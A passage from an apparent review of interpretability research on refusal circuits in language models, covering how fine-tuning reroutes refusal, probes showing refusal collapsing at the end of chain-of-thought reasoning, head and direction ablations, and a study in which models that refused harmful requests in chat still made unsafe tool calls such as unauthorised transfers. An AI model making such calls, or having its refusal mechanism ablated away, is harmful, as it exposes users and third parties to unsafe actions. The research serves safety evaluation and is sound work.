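After training on the reference replies, Llama refused every harmful prompt in the test, but ablating the direction had almost no effect. The new direction resembled the original, so comparing the two vectors would not have revealed the change. The researchers measured the direction at a fixed layer and token position, so refusal may now depend on a direction elsewhere. The same training had a weaker effect in Mistral, where ablation removed 42% of refusals before the training and 19% after.

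Fine-tuning can reuse the existing components without preserving the circuit. This is a problem for methods that locate a circuit once and rely on it later, such as the anchoring method of Liu and colleagues. Even if the anchor holds, researchers have to ablate the circuit again in the trained model to check whether refusal still depends on it.

Using a circuit only to choose which weights to train is less risky, because the method can succeed even if the circuit changes. *SafeEvo* confined safety training to the weights of the base model's refusal circuit. Over four seeds in Llama, the trained model gave harmful replies to 5.5% of requests on average, compared with 20.3% after training an equal number of randomly chosen weights. But the choice of weights does not always matter. With a different training objective in Qwen-2.5-7B, both versions gave harmful replies to 0% of requests.

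### Refusal that disappears at the end of the reasoning

In a reasoning model, a circuit can affect refusal during the chain of thought. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the tokens that mark its end. Safer models showed little or no drop.

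The probe may partly detect a harmful topic, because it was trained on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered. The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models answer, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

They also used the probe to find attention heads that, like the last-layer attention in Sarvam-30B, seemed to work against refusal near the end of the process. Two distilled models, based on Llama and Qwen, originally gave harmful replies to about 32% of direct requests. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced this to below 10%.

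Yin and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair can limit such ablations and that they did not examine MLPs. They report no ablation of random heads, and they count any reply without harmful content as a refusal. They limited the ablation to keep the text from breaking down, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because they do not report how many refusals were coherent.

### Refusing in words but making the call

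Models increasingly act as agents, which use software tools by writing structured calls, such as an instruction to transfer money. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to these calls. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law for ordinary chat and for a setting with tools. They used fixed rules to flag a call as unsafe if, for example, it lacked a required authorisation or asked for protected data.

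All five models made unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat. To find out why, the researchers computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts. They ablated it in chat and, in a separate test, restored each tool run's coordinate along it to its value on the matching chat prompt:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those refused requests | Chat refusal before and after ablation | Unsafe calls prevented by patching |
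|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 71% → 59% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 66% → 100% | 90% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 68% → 33% | 34% |

Command R7B had a low rate of unsafe calls only because it rarely made calls. It made a call on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

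The coordinate was lower with tools than in chat in every model except Llama, and a low coordinate predicted unsafe calls in all five models. In four of the models, restoring the coordinate prevented fewer than half of these calls. In most cases where this worked, the model made no call, and 80% to 96% of the calls that patched models still made were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether the call is safe.

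The direction was a poor candidate in some models. Ablating a direction that produces refusal should reduce refusal, but in Qwen and Gemma it increased. The researchers had chosen the layer where the average activations for harmful and benign prompts were furthest apart. Because activations usually grow with depth, this method tends to select late layers, and in every model the chosen layer was more than 80% of the way through. Only Command R7B's direction passed the check that Arditi and colleagues used to exclude directions whose removal disturbs the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. A better direction, or one patched at an earlier layer, might prevent more unsafe calls.

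The prompts in the tool setting also mentioned the tools explicitly, so part of the difference may come from the wording rather than the tools. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe calls on refused requests from 63% to 39% in Qwen and from 25% to 3% in Gemma, so the gap depends on the system prompt as well as the model.

### When to test a circuit again

Researchers should retest a circuit after any change to the model's weights, even if refusal rates stay the same. They should also retest it before extending a claim to a new language, kind of refusal, system prompt or form of output, even if the weights haven't changed. Each test should measure the outcome the claim is about, such as the tool calls an agent makes or the reply a reasoning model gives after its chain of thought.

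To check whether they need to search for a new circuit, researchers can first ablate the original one in the new setting, alongside a matched random control. If the model still refuses but the ablation no longer has an effect, as in Llama after training on reference replies, they need to look for another route to refusal or a backup.

If the model has stopped refusing in the new setting, patching is more useful than ablation because there is little refusal left to remove. Researchers can copy the circuit's activations from a setting in which the model refuses into the matching prompt in the new setting. If refusal returns, the later layers can still respond to the circuit, and the new prompts probably don't activate it strongly enough. If refusal doesn't return, the later layers may have changed, or something else may be counteracting the circuit.

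These checks can be done with fairly few prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 60 per checkpoint, which is enough to distinguish an ablation that removes 6% of refusals from one that removes 71%, but too few to detect small changes reliably.
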